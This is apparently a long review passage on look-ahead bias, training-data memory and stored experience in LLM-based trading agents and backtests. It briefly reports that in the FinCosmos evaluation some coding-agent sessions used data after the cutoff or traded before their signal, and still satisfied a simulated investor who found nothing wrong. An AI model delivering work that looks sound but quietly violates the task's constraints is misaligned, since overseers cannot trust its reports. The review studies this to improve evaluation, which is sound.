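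Zhang and colleagues did not test how using a list of surviving companies affects results, and their own data may be biased in this way. At least 422 of their 439 US companies have prices on every day from 2010 to 2024, so few can have failed or been taken over in that time. This doesn't distort a comparison between two tests on the same shares, but it may inflate the returns in both. Suppose an index had ten members in 2015, of which eight later gained 50% and two went bankrupt. An investor who put equal amounts into all ten would have made 20%. An agent that looks up today's members and tests on those will include only the eight survivors and report 50%.

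Company accounts and economic statistics cause a similar problem, because they come out after the period they cover and their publishers later revise them. A database may list a company's first-quarter profit under 31 March, although investors first saw the figure in May and the company corrected it a year later. An agent that downloads the figure today and uses it for a simulated trade in April has the corrected profit before investors had seen even the original. A sound test needs each figure as first published and its publication date.

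Retrieved documents can carry the wrong date too. A web page published in March 2020 and rewritten in June may still show the March date. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) lists inaccurate publication dates among the errors that can remain even in a carefully dated text collection. The date when someone saved a copy of the page is safer, because a page saved in 2015 may date from the 1990s but can't contain news from 2016. In *DatedGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) sort web pages by this date for the models described below.

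### Agents that build their own backtests

Most benchmarks give an agent clean data and a fixed timeline, so they can't test whether it would avoid these errors on its own. *FinCosmos* (Cao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) provides neither. A language model plays an investor who reveals the details of a strategy only when the agent asks. The agent has to find the data on the web or through a financial data service, write the backtest and deliver the files. Programs then check that no data is dated after the investor's cutoff, that every trade is dated later than its signal, and that companies had announced the figures used by the time of the trade.

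Four coding agents, including Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 and Codex with GPT-6.1 Sol, each attempted ten tasks three times. Of the 120 sessions, 55 kept their data within the date limit and 63 passed the trade-timing check. Codex stayed within the date limit in 24 of its 30 sessions, while the other three agents each did so in 9 to 11. No session met every requirement, which also included the right strategy and returns that a program could reproduce.

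These figures overstate how often the agents used information from the future, because an agent also failed if it delivered nothing a program could check. The conditions were hard too, with 70% of turns reaching a five-minute limit. It is more worrying that 15 of the 35 sessions that satisfied the simulated investor used data from after the cutoff or traded before their signal, by Cao and colleagues' count. The investor had read the reports and found nothing wrong. But these errors are avoidable. An agent that kept notes between attempts and received the programs' feedback passed every check on all ten tasks, after a median of about 35 attempts per task.

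### Outcomes in the model's memory

Even with perfect data, a backtest can use information from the future if the language model read it in training. In July 2020 Kodak, the photography company, announced a $765 million government loan to make drug ingredients, and the next day its shares traded up by about 318%. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, gave Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta with a training cutoff in December 2023, only the company's name, ticker symbol and the date of the jump. They asked whether the shares had gone up or down, and the model gave "up" a probability of 0.9999. If this model calls the loan headline good news in a backtest, nobody can tell from the answer whether it interpreted the headline or recalled the price jump.

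Models can also retain exact figures. *MemGuard-Alpha* (2026) cites work by Lopez-Lira and colleagues in which GPT-4o recalled closing levels of the S&P 500 index from its training period, at times almost perfectly. But memory is uneven. Gao and colleagues tested Llama on company-days between 2012 and 2023. It was at least 95% committed to a direction on about 23% of them and put nearly all its probability on "unknown" on about 42%. Its average commitment peaked in 2020, when the press covered market swings heavily.

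### Comparing results before and after the cutoff

The most direct way to detect the problem is to run the same agent on dates before and after the model's training cutoff. *Look-Ahead-Bench* (2026) subtracts the buy-and-hold return from the agent's return in each period and treats a drop in this difference after the cutoff as a sign of possible look-ahead.

*Profit Mirage* (Li, Zeng et al., 2025) applied the idea to five agents, including FinMem, QuantAgent and TradingAgents. All ran on GPT-4o, whose knowledge cutoff is October 2023, and traded NASDAQ-100 shares. They were tested on the second and third quarters of 2021, before the cutoff, and on the second half of 2024, after it. The market rose 13% to 14% in both periods, but the agents' Sharpe ratios were 51% to 62% lower in the later one, and their returns were 50% to 72% lower.

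The drop is large and consistent, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. With half a year of data, chance alone typically moves an annual Sharpe ratio by about 1.4 in either direction. The five agents traded the same shares in the same two periods, so their results are not independent. Two markets with equal overall gains can also differ in how easy they were to trade.

Li and colleagues also describe the later returns as a "statistical zero", but their own results contradict this. In their separate test on Apple, Nvidia, Tesla, BYD, Tencent and Bitcoin from July 2024 to June 2025, TradingAgents and the two other multi-agent systems beat buying and holding on all six assets. TradingAgents made 59% on Nvidia, compared with 28% for buying and holding. One year of results on six assets is too little to establish skill, but it doesn't support the claim that returns disappeared after the cutoff.

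### Altered inputs and recall probes

A second approach changes the agent's inputs. Li and colleagues took ten well-known US shares at 30 moments each between January 2022 and June 2023, then removed news events, replaced price histories and altered indicators. An agent that relies on its inputs should often change its decision in response. FinMem kept its decision in 82% of cases, and TradingAgents, the most responsive agent, did so in 69%.

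That shows that the agents' decisions depended little on their inputs, but memory is only one possible reason. An agent that recommends buying Nvidia whatever the news would score just as badly without recalling any prices. Repeating the alterations on dates after the cutoff would help to separate the two explanations. Li and colleagues instead built the measure into their own system, FactFin, in which the model writes trading code and the system gives preference to code whose decisions change when the inputs are altered. Only 24% to 34% of FactFin's decisions stayed unchanged, but it had been optimised for that measure.

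Replacing company names is a narrower alteration. In *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis* (2023), Glasserman and Lin had GPT-3.5 judge news headlines with the original names and with replacements. Hiding the names raised profits on dates before the model's training cutoff, especially for large companies, although it should have lowered them if memory of later events helped. They concluded that the model's general knowledge of a company distracted it from the headline, and that this reduced profits more than any memory of outcomes raised them. Comparing named and anonymous text therefore measures two opposing effects together, so a small difference doesn't prove that there was no look-ahead.

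Recall probes test a model's memory without any trading. *Profit Mirage* includes 2,000 questions about market events, such as Nvidia's closing price on a given day. The average scores of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Grok-3 ranged from 85% on prices to 93% on the effects of events. A price answer earned full marks within 1% of the true figure and half marks within 3%, which is hard to achieve by guessing. The event questions are easier to guess, since most people could work out how a bank's collapse affected shares.

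A high score proves that the model holds the information, but an agent may hold it and still not use it in a trade. Gao and colleagues designed a test for this second step. They collected 91,357 Bloomberg headlines about 1,587 companies from 2012 to 2023 and had Llama rate each as good (+1), neutral (0) or bad (−1) for the share price. They also ran the probe from the Kodak example for each company and date. The probabilities of "up" and "down" added together give a recall score between 0 and 1. They then fitted

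next-day return = a × rating + b × recall + c × (rating × recall) + other terms

If the model only interprets headlines, its ratings should be no more accurate where its recall is strong, so c should be zero. The estimate of c was 0.162 (t-statistic 3.64), and the estimate of a was 0.141. A rating one step higher was therefore associated with a next-day return 0.14 percentage points higher where the model recalled nothing, and 0.30 points higher where it was fully confident that it recalled the outcome. Without the recall terms, the difference was 0.21 points across all headlines. If the formula is right, about a third of the apparent effect came from memory.

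Another possible reading is that headlines matter more on the days that the press covered most, which are also the days the model recalls best. However, the direction that the model recalled without seeing any headline also predicted returns, but only in the half of the sample where recall was stronger. This result is harder to explain without memory.

The same study contains good evidence that the model could judge the effect of news it had never read, although memory had inflated the earlier results. On 7,568 headlines from 2024, after the cutoff, the recall score was practically zero, but a rating one step higher was still associated with a return 0.44 points higher (t-statistic 6.47). The estimate of c was no longer significant, but this adds little because recall hardly varied.

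### Instructions and anonymous text

The easiest remedy, telling the model to ignore everything after the simulated date, doesn't work well. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026), which evaluates forecasts of economic statistics, cites evidence that such an instruction only partly suppresses knowledge of later facts.

Anonymising the text takes little more work, but researchers have to decide how much to remove. *Anonymization and Information Loss* (2025) lists finance studies that deleted the names of companies, people and products, and others that deleted dates as well. Any deletion can also remove information a forecast needs. GPT-3.5 did better without company names, but an agent could hardly compare two firms' products without them.

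Hiding details may not be enough either. In *MemTrial* (2026), language models divide money among asset classes. With the dates hidden and no stored experience to consult, GPT-4.1 mini beat an equal split by 0.13 percentage points per month in the period before its training cutoff and trailed it by 0.10 afterwards. The earlier advantage persisted with the dates hidden, either because the model could recognise the period from the other data or because the advantage had a different cause.

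### Models trained only on earlier text

A model trained only on text from before 2016 can't have learned what happened that year. He, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models*, trained a pair of small models, ChronoBERT and ChronoGPT, for every year from 1999 to 2024. As a check, they had ChronoBERT name the winners of US presidential elections. No version correctly named a first-term president elected after its training text ended.

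He et al. then used the models to predict next-day returns from newswire headlines between 2008 and 2023, buying the tenth of shares with the best forecasts and selling short the tenth with the worst. ChronoBERT had a Sharpe ratio of 4.80. Llama 3.1, which is more than 50 times larger and was trained on text covering most of the test period, had 4.90, and the difference was not significant. They concluded that look-ahead bias in this task was modest. However, their method limits how much a model's memory of later events can affect the results, because the language model only converts headlines into numbers and a separate regression, fitted to earlier months, makes the forecast.

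Yan and colleagues used language models more directly, to label about 61,000 company headlines as good, bad or neutral. They trained twelve models with yearly cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. When each year's headlines went to the model trained on text up to the year before, a portfolio built from the labels had a Sharpe ratio of 3.20. When the 2024 model labelled every year's headlines, the ratio was 3.65. Look-ahead therefore raised the ratio by about 14%.

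The overall effect of a one-standard-deviation change in the label was 28.3 basis points in the clean test and 33.0 in the contaminated one, a difference of 4.7. The paper's abstract highlights a different, larger figure, a look-ahead premium of 26.4 basis points, which measures how strongly returns followed the part of the 2024 model's labels that differed from the earlier model's.

These models take a lot of computing for what they can do. Yan and colleagues spent about 2,000 hours on an A100, a data-centre chip, to train each one, and also had to prevent leaks of future information in the later training. A modern language model wrote the practice questions and answers for that stage, so a program rejected any that contained more than common connecting words and material from the dated source page. The finished models have 1.3 billion parameters and score 23% to 24% on MMLU, an exam with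 four options per question, which is no better than guessing. They can label a headline, but they probably can't plan research or write a backtest.

### Subtracting what the model recalls

A different remedy keeps the capable model and tries to cancel its memory while it answers. In Li, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, the method is called FinCAD. For each word of the answer, the model calculates scores for the possible next words twice, once with the financial data in front of it and once with a prompt that tells it to recall what happened. FinCAD combines them as

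adjusted score = (1 + α) × score with data − α × score from memory

Suppose the model's scores with data are 2 for "buy" and 1 for "sell", which gives "buy" a probability of 73%. From memory alone, the scores are 3 and 0. With α at 0.5, both adjusted scores are 1.5 and the probability of "buy" falls to 50%. The value of α rises when the model's confidence about a given stock on a given date is higher than usual, and is zero otherwise.

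Li, Wang and Ma tested five models on Nvidia, Microsoft, Apple, Netflix and Amazon. For one model, Qwen2.5-14B, the FinCAD correction reduced the results for 2010 to 2020 by an average of 45%. On Nvidia, $100,000 grew to $1,089,000 without the correction and to $237,000 with it. In 2025, after the cutoff, the correction barely changed the results, as expected if it removes only the effect of the model's memory.

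It is less clear that the corrected figures are more accurate. An investor who bought and held Nvidia would have ended the decade with $1,379,000, more than the supposedly contaminated model. The uncorrected model beat buying and holding in only two of the ten detailed tests of Qwen and a second model, Phi-4-14B, on these five shares. If memory improved the results, the effect was surprisingly small, and FinCAD may also have removed some ordinary reasons to own a rising share.

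A comparison between models is more encouraging. Li, Wang and Ma ranked eleven models by their Sharpe ratios on an S&P 500 fund for 2010 to 2020 and again for 2025. The average rank correlation between the periods was 0.78 without a correction and 0.85 with FinCAD. It fell to 0.55 when they anonymised the names and to 0.48 when they told the models not to look ahead. With only eleven models and one later year, the improvement from FinCAD could be due to chance.

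FinCAD roughly doubles the number of model calculations per word and needs access to the model's internal word scores, which many commercial services don't provide. One of the five models scored 21 percentage points lower on a school mathematics test when FinCAD ran at a fixed strength. Nobody has yet tested the method on models above 14 billion parameters, and Li, Wang and Ma say it removes only part of the bias.

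### Long contaminated tests and short clean ones

Testing an agent only on data from after its model's training cutoff ensures that the model can't remember the outcomes, provided the cutoff date is right and no retrieved document reveals them. But this leaves very little data. It may take a decade of returns to distinguish a decent strategy from luck, and a newly released model may have only months. Llama-3.3-70B now has almost three years of data after its cutoff, but few investors would build a new agent on a model that old. The test period starts over with each new model, and if developers keep adjusting an agent to the few months available, those months become part of the search period.

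The longer test can still be more accurate. With one clean year, the standard error of a Sharpe ratio is 1. With ten contaminated years it is 0.32, but the result also includes a bias from the model's memory that more data won't reduce. When both kinds of error are counted, the ten-year test is closer to the truth on average if the bias is below about 0.95. Yan and colleagues measured a bias of 0.45.

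That argument only works if someone knows the size of the bias, which varies with the model, the shares and the task. The argument is also unsafe for choosing between agents, because the agent that remembers most may rank highest. Of the eleven models Li, Wang and Ma tested, Qwen2.5-14B ranked second on the contaminated decade and seventh in 2025.

The shortage of clean data matters more for strategies that make few independent bets. Llama's headline ratings reached a t-statistic above 6 in one clean year because they covered thousands of separate events. An agent that trades only one company's shares, or moves in and out of the whole market, makes far fewer independent bets and may need decades of clean data. Live tests close both routes to future information, but they can't shorten the time needed to collect enough data.

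When an agent writes formulas, a probe about particular shares and dates wouldn't reveal whether the model chose a formula it had read was successful. Of the remedies above, only using a model trained on earlier text or testing on data from after the cutoff deals with this case.

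## How stored experience shapes the next signal

An operator can read, edit or delete an agent's knowledge base, whereas the memory its language model acquired in training is hard to inspect. The agent consults the knowledge base before it writes the next signal, so the stored contents and the way the agent searches them determine which ideas it tries again.

### What a knowledge base holds

The simplest store is a list of finished signals and their scores. QuantAgent's records are fuller, and they cover failures as well as successes.

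Newer systems store something more general than individual signals. *FactorMiner* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) condenses each batch of trials into short rules about which kinds of formula to try and which to avoid. *AlphaMemo* (Yu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) keeps statistics on edits, such as how often a signal improved after the agent lengthened its averaging period. Before the search starts, *X-ALPHA* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) fills part of the store with ideas from financial research reports.

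If a store keeps only successful ideas, the agent may test a failed idea again, and nobody can tell how many trials were run, a number needed to correct for luck. AlphaMemo logs every attempt, including formulas that failed to run. FactorMiner records each candidate's score and the reason for accepting or rejecting it.

### How the agent finds a record

A store soon holds more than a language model can usefully read at once, so the agent has to pick a few records. In QuantAgent, the agent writes a query, and a program converts it into an embedding, a list of numbers designed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The program then returns the records whose lists are closest to the query's.

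Suppose the query asks for signals about shares that rebound after a sharp fall, and the store holds these five invented records.

| Stored signal | Similarity to the query | Similarity to the 5-day reversal |
|---|---|---|
| 5-day reversal | 0.92 | – |
| 6-day reversal | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| 10-day reversal | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Quiet trading before a rise | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Overnight price gap | 0.55 | 0.30 |

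If the agent reads the three closest records, it gets three versions of one signal, and its next proposal will probably be a fourth version. Once that version is stored too, the next query will find even more versions of the same signal. *AlphaAgentEvo* makes the related point that groups of agents without long-term planning and reflection can fall into repetitive routines.

To select more varied records, the program can subtract from each record's score half of that record's similarity to the closest one already picked. Once the program has picked the 5-day reversal, the 6-day version scores 0.91 − 0.49 = 0.42 and the quiet-trading signal scores 0.70 − 0.20 = 0.50, so the agent reads about quiet trading next. Wang and colleagues say that QuantAgent's retrieval should balance accuracy against variety, but they don't give a rule for doing so.

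Narrow retrieval can help an agent refine a real signal by leading it to test similar ones. It also makes the trials more alike, which lowers the chance that the best result looks good only by luck. But if the first few successes were lucky, the agent will use the rest of its budget to test variations of spurious signals.

### The argument that more records bring better signals

The mathematical argument for QuantAgent concerns its regret, which is how Wang and colleagues measure its shortfall from the best possible behaviour:

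regret = sum over all steps of (value of the best possible behaviour − value of the agent's behaviour)

Each step is one draft in the inner loop, which produces T drafts in each of the K passes through the outer loop. The claim is that regret grows more slowly than the total number of steps, K × T, so the average shortfall per step shrinks towards zero. For example, if regret equalled the square root of the number of steps, it would be 10 after 100 steps and 100 after 10,000, and the average would fall from 0.1 to 0.01.

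The argument compares the real market with two approximations of it: the description in the knowledge base and the representation the language model forms after reading some of the records.

To close the gap between the two approximations, Wang and colleagues assume that the model correctly updates its beliefs with each new piece of information it reads, and that it plans well given those beliefs. Under these assumptions, the model's beliefs match the knowledge base after enough drafts and retrieved records.

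Bounding the gap between the knowledge base and the real market also requires the agent to be pessimistic, meaning that it marks down any course of action for which it has few records. A known theorem about learning from a fixed set of data then limits the agent's remaining loss to the uncertainty about what the records don't cover. Each pass through the outer loop adds a record, so coverage should improve and the loss should shrink. The proof is a sketch, and it takes its main results from earlier work on reinforcement learning, in which programs learn from rewards.

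This reasoning works for a market that stays the same. Real markets change, partly because investors trade on the patterns they find, as suggested by the fall in returns after academics publish a pattern. A thousand records from 2023 describe that year in more detail than a hundred would, but they may not be much more useful for predicting 2026.

The feedback is a bigger problem, because repeating a backtest doesn't average out luck the way repeating a move in a game of chance does. The same code tested on the same year gives the same figure every time. After 1,000 passes, QuantAgent would have the 2023 Sharpe ratios of 1,000 signals, each still with a standard error of about 1. An agent that learned this environment perfectly would choose the signal that did best in 2023, even if all 1,000 were worthless.

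Pessimism, which means marking down ideas that have had little testing, could reduce this risk, but QuantAgent's published procedure does not include it. The writer can copy a high-scoring signal even if the score was due to luck. The coverage condition also may not hold if retrieval keeps returning the same kind of signal, because new records then add little coverage.

Stored experience helps when the feedback is exact. In *Knowledge-Centric Self-Improvement*, Wang, Yoon and colleagues (2026) gave puzzles and programming tasks to agents that each started afresh and shared only a store of past attempts, discussion posts and condensed lessons. Using Claude Haiku 4.5, these agents solved 64% of 50 software tasks over ten rounds. The better of two systems that rewrite the agent itself solved 54%, at more than three times the cost. But code that fails a test will fail it again if rerun, so the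 recorded lesson stays true. A trading signal's profit or loss in a backtest may be due to luck, so a lesson recorded from it may be wrong.

### What QuantAgent's experiment measured

The QuantAgent experiment can't show whether the theory holds for markets. Its data covered only 500 Chinese shares in 2023, and Wang and colleagues describe no later test period and no trading costs.

They sorted the signals by when the agent wrote them, divided them into equal groups, and compared early groups with late ones. For individual signals, they tracked the share of valid output, the IC, the return and the Sharpe ratio. They see an upward trend in all four measures but concede that no significant differences are apparent.

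Two other comparisons favoured the later signals more clearly. Wang and colleagues trained XGBoost, a model built from decision trees, to forecast returns from the stored signals, and its error fell as signals accumulated. This result alone is weak evidence that the signals improved, because more inputs usually allow a closer fit, but they report the same trend for models trained on separate groups of signals. The same trend in later data would be good evidence that the agent was learning. Only data from 2023 were available, however, so the agent may just have become better at fitting that year.

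In the other comparison, GPT-4 judged which of two signals expressed a given trading idea more accurately, and it picked later signals more often. This result is useful to a researcher who wants ideas turned into code, but it doesn't show that the ideas make money. Wang and colleagues list the agent's dependence on the quality of its knowledge base among the remaining problems.

### How AlphaMemo credits an edit

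AlphaMemo addresses a weakness of stores that reward high-scoring signals. A new signal may score well only because the agent made it from one that was already good.

The agent picks a parent from the signals it has accepted, chooses one of ten kinds of edit, and has a language model write the new signal, the child. The edit might add a condition, change the number of days in an average, or swap one input for another. A program then compares the parent's formula with the child's to identify the edit the model made, which may differ from the one requested.

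The score is the ICIR, the average IC divided by its standard deviation over time, with any minus sign removed. A high ICIR means that the signal predicted returns consistently. The credit for an edit is

credit = child's score − average score of earlier children of similar parents

Parent signals count as similar if their own scores fall in the same band (low, medium or high). The agent keeps a separate average of this credit for each category of parent signal. Here is an invented example of two edits to signals in the same category.

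| Edit | Parent's band | Usual score of such a parent's children | Score of this child | Absolute credit | AlphaMemo's credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a condition on volume | High | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.28 | −0.02 |
| Lengthen the averaging period | Low | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.18 | +0.06 |

Absolute credit gives an edit its child's full score, so the agent would favour the volume condition. But that edit did slightly worse than edits to strong parents usually do. Lengthening the average did 50% better than the usual edit to a weak parent, so it earns more credit once the agent adjusts for the parent's strength. The adjustment is rough because parents within a band still differ, and Yu and colleagues don't claim that it identifies what caused the improvement.

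One good result is also weak evidence, so AlphaMemo multiplies the average credit by a confidence between 0 and 1:

confidence = min(1, n/n₀) × (1 − H/2) × max(0, 1 − σ/(|μ| + 0.03))

Here n is the number of times the agent has tried the edit, n₀ is the number needed for full weight, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the edit's credit. H measures how mixed the outcomes are. It is 1 if the agent accepted half of the children and approaches 0 if it accepted nearly all or nearly none.

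Suppose four tries earned credits of 0.10, 0.08, 0.04 and 0.02, the agent accepted three of the children, and full weight requires eight tries. The three factors are about 0.50, 0.54 and 0.65. Their product is 0.18, so the average credit of 0.06 is reduced to about 0.01. If there were fewer than two tries, the credit would be zero.

AlphaMemo treats failures more severely. A child signal fails if its score is below 0.10 or its correlation with an accepted signal is above 0.70, so profitable copies of accepted signals fail too. After five tries, an edit receives a penalty proportional to half its failure rate. If at least 80% of its children have failed, the penalty doubles and the agent ignores any credit. The agent can still choose a penalized edit, because it picks 35% of its later edits at random.

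### What AlphaMemo's memory added

Yu and colleagues tested the parts of this design on shares in the CSI 500, an index of mid-sized Chinese companies, and the S&P 500. Each run made 500 attempts with the model DeepSeek v4 Flash. The agent searched data from 2016 to 2020, and its memory stayed frozen during the test on data from 2022 to 2025. This is a much better test than one using a single year of data, although the language model may have learned something about the test years in training.

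The table gives averages over three random seeds, with the standard deviation between seeds.

| Version | CSI 500 Sharpe ratio | CSI 500 ICIR | S&P 500 Sharpe ratio | S&P 500 ICIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full memory | 0.40 ± 0.18 | 0.27 ± 0.06 | 0.71 ± 0.21 | 0.16 ± 0.10 |
| No memory | 0.24 ± 0.08 | 0.19 ± 0.03 | 0.68 ± 0.03 | 0.19 ± 0.02 |
| Absolute credit | 0.30 ± 0.13 | 0.25 ± 0.08 | 0.67 ± 0.07 | 0.16 ± 0.04 |
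| No discount for thin evidence | 0.38 ± 0.10 | 0.19 ± 0.01 | 0.69 ± 0.11 | 0.15 ± 0.16 |
| No failure penalty | 0.24 ± 0.10 | 0.20 ± 0.06 | 0.74 ± 0.07 | 0.19 ± 0.05 |

On Chinese shares, full memory had the highest averages, and its ICIR was higher than that of the version without memory in all three seeds, by 0.10, 0.10 and 0.03. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because the differences have a t-statistic of 3.2, and with only three pairs of runs it would have to exceed 4.3 to be significant at the 5% level.

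In the American results, memory slightly raised the average Sharpe ratio but lowered the average ICIR, mainly because one of the three seeds did much worse with memory. The version without a failure penalty had the best average on both measures.

The experiment provides very little evidence on whether relative credit is better than absolute credit, because credit hardly affected the agent's choices. In this comparison, credit had a weight of 0.04 and the failure penalty a weight of 1. By the published formula, a credit of 0.06 at full confidence adds 0.0024 to an edit's score, while an edit that fails half the time loses 0.25. The agent also adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, about four times the effect of the credit. Differences between edits' scores therefore came mostly from their failure records. This fits the Chinese results, where the agent performed about as well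 without the penalty as it did with no memory.

The same arithmetic indicates roughly how much the results vary by chance. Removing the discount for thin evidence changes only the credit term, which is too small to matter much, yet the ICIR on Chinese shares fell from 0.27 to 0.19. Chance differences between runs probably explain most of that drop. The advantage of relative over absolute credit was only 0.02.

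The settings also mattered more than the presence of memory. Yu and colleagues tried 15 combinations of settings on Chinese shares, running each twice, and the average Sharpe ratio ranged from 0.14 to 0.48. All of these ratios ignore trading costs. They also include the market's gains, so a ratio of 0.71 on American shares doesn't mean the signals beat the index.

The case for relative credit rests on its logic, which is sound. A fair test would weight the credit heavily enough to change the agent's decisions and use many more seeds.

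### FactorMiner's forbidden directions

FactorMiner searches for signals that forecast returns ten minutes ahead. It stores recommended and forbidden search directions, along with general lessons. It retrieves these by matching them against the current state of its signal library and its recent reasons for rejecting candidates.

"Forbidden" means too similar to signals already in the library, whether or not the signal is profitable. In normal use, the agent accepts a signal only if its IC is at least 0.04 and its correlation with every signal in the library is below 0.5. However, a much stronger signal can replace a single similar one.

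The forbidden list includes variants of a signal that compares the latest price with the volume-weighted average price. The original signal is in the library, and a decision-tree model trained on all 110 signals relied on it more than on any other. The rule therefore stops the agent from repeatedly rewriting its most useful signal, as it would probably do if it retrieved records by score alone.

Wang and colleagues tested FactorMiner with and without its memory, using looser limits. With memory, 96 candidates (60%) passed the minimum IC, compared with 32 (20%) without it. But 55% of the passing candidates were too similar to other signals when the agent had memory, compared with 44% when it didn't. That left about 43 distinct signals with memory, 2.4 times the roughly 18 without it.

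The higher rate of duplicates is a little surprising, since the memory is supposed to prevent them. The recommended directions may lead the agent to familiar formulas more than the forbidden ones keep it away from them. It is also harder to find a distinct signal as the library grows. Once FactorMiner's library had more than 70 signals, even strong candidates increasingly resembled existing ones.

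Passing the minimum IC shows only that a signal worked in the search period, but FactorMiner's signals also did well on later data. The agent searched for signals in 2024 data, and its 40 best for the CSI 500 had an average IC of 0.083 in 2025, compared with 0.027 for randomly generated formulas. These figures ignore each signal's sign, so a signal whose direction reversed in 2025 still counts as a success. The full library still predicted returns in the first three months of 2026, with a monthly IC between 0.048 and 0.062.

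The advantage shrinks when investors use a better method to combine the signals. A simple average of FactorMiner's 40 signals had an IC of 0.150, more than twice the 0.070 of the random formulas. With Lasso, a regression that drops unhelpful inputs, FactorMiner's signals had an IC of 0.146 and the random formulas 0.138. A published set of hand-written formulas did better than FactorMiner under Lasso in three of the four markets tested. FactorMiner's memory helped it find stronger individual signals, but a good method of combining weak signals recovered much of the same information.

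Wang and colleagues leave trading costs to future work. This is a serious omission for ten-minute forecasts, because acting on them may require many trades a day.

### Research reports in X-Alpha

An agent that learns only from its own trials starts with whatever ideas its language model generates. X-Alpha starts with research reports, and Liu and colleagues used 2,120 of them in one comparison. A language model discards any passage whose idea can't be tested on daily prices and volumes, such as one about changes in analysts' forecasts. It turns the rest into short research questions. For example, a passage about several moving averages rising together becomes a question about whether trends continue. The model then sorts the questions into 48 fixed categories and merges near-duplicates.

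Distilling the reports in this way helped only slightly. In the test years 2022 to 2025, signals based on the distilled questions had an average rank IC (the IC calculated from ranks instead of raw values) of 0.0080, compared with 0.0075 for signals based on the raw reports. If some of the reports date from the test years, both figures may also reflect information from the future.

X-Alpha's own results then enter the store. The best signals become "good" records with a reusable principle, and signals that fail the basic tests become "bad" records with an explanation and a warning. Only the ideas behind the best signals enter the long-term memory of each category. Before each new cycle, a planner searches summaries of the last four cycles for an open question. After several cycles about selling pressure and liquidity, for instance, it chose to study whether the shape of a day's price range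 becomes informative when trading volume is high.

This kind of memory widened the search. Liu and colleagues compared it with a planner that kept one theme and with one that chose themes at random, taking 100 signals from each in five separate experiments. They estimated that each hundred contained 45 independent signals with memory, 27 with a fixed theme and 30 with random themes. In the test years, the ten most promising signals had a rank IC of 0.026 with memory and 0.021 with a fixed theme.

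Testing more signals raises the best result expected by chance, but the effect is small. Going from 27 to 45 independent worthless signals raises the expected best Sharpe ratio over one year from 2.03 to 2.24. That increase seems a reasonable tradeoff for testing more ideas.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether the content of the feedback mattered. In each of two experiments, they generated 100 signals with real records of success and failure, 100 with randomly chosen records and 100 with none. The five most promising signals had an average rank IC of 0.043 with real feedback, 0.007 with random feedback and 0.008 with none. This is the clearest evidence among these systems that an agent can learn something useful from its past trials, although there were only two experiments and the five signals may share one idea.

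X-Alpha's overall results are harder to attribute to memory. Groups of its signals beat the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, by an average of 12.9% a year after costs, compared with 7.6% for the next best of 22 other methods. However, each method that generates signals contributed 1,500 candidates, and X-Alpha's had already passed its strictest screening, while the other methods' candidates only had to be valid. X-Alpha therefore had many more trials, which could produce better signals even without a better memory.

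### What each design leaves untried

| System | Tends to repeat | Avoids | Never tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuantAgent | Ideas that resemble its stored records | Faults that earlier reviews describe | Signals that need company accounts or news |
| AlphaMemo | Edits that beat the usual result for similar parents | Edits that keep producing weak or duplicate signals | Improving a signal it has rejected |
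| FactorMiner | Kinds of formula that have entered the library | Formulas that resemble the library | Signals that need more than prices and trading volumes |
| X-Alpha | Principles behind its best signals | Assumptions it blames for failures | Ideas that its filter removed from the reports |

Suppose a signal in AlphaMemo needs two changes to improve, and the first one alone lowers its score below 0.10. The agent rejects the intermediate version and can't use it as a parent, so it will find the improvement only if the language model happens to make both changes at once.

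Restricting the data is usually a deliberate choice, and it makes signals easier to test. But it also pushes all four systems towards the same kinds of pattern, because they search mainly or entirely in prices and trading data.

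## How false, outdated or altered records mislead an agent

A knowledge base helps an agent only if most of its records are true. Backtests supply nearly all of the records, and when real signals are rare, even fairly good backtests add mostly false records.

### What share of stored successes is real

Suppose an agent tries 1,000 candidate signals, of which 20 predict returns. Its test passes half of the real signals and 5% of the worthless ones. The agent then stores 10 real signals and 49 worthless ones (5% of 980) as successes, so only 17% of the recorded successes are real.

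A stricter test raises that share, but it also rejects more real signals. The table assumes normally distributed results and equally strong real signals.

| Chance that a worthless signal passes | Real signals stored | Worthless signals stored | True share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | 49 | 17% |
| 1% | 5 | 10 | 34% |
| 0.1% | 1.5 | 1 | 60% |
| 5% in each of two tests on separate data | 5 | 2.5 | 67% |

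The last row shows the results of repeating the original test on data that the search never used. This approach keeps as many real signals as the 1% test and only a quarter as many false ones, but it needs twice as much data.

These figures depend heavily on the assumption that 20 candidates are real. If 200 were real, the original test would pass 100 real signals and 40 worthless ones, so 71% of the stored records would be true. Chen's accounting ratios look more like this second case, because most of those that passed were real. An agent that searches one year of prices is probably closer to the first case, because few real signals are strong enough to stand out in so little data.

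In the first case, an agent that picks a stored success at random as a template will pick a worthless one five times in six. Suppose it writes one variant of every stored signal, and the variants' results on the search period have a 0.9 correlation with the originals' results. A new worthless idea passes the test 5% of the time, but a variant of a worthless signal that has already passed will pass about 64% of the time, because its result largely repeats the chance result that let the original pass.

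About 31 of the 49 false records therefore produce a second false record. If variants of real signals are as strong as their parents, eight or nine of the ten variants will also pass. Real signals still make up less than 20% of the recorded successes, but the store now holds about 80 false ones, many of which seem to confirm one another.

### How errors spread

A coding error can do more damage than luck because it often produces a higher score. Guo and colleagues described how leaked future data can become a stored precedent. They found such a leak in an earlier version of AQuA, in which one agent wrote the code and another reviewed it for look-ahead.

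The code for one input divided the volume traded since the open by the current day's total volume, which nobody knows until the close. If two million shares had traded by 11 a.m., a value of 20% meant that another eight million would trade that day. The reviewing agent approved the input because its description mentioned only past volume. The researchers became suspicious when the input's IC was far higher than that of similar inputs, and found the error by checking the code by hand. This failure led them to restrict what AQuA's agents can write.

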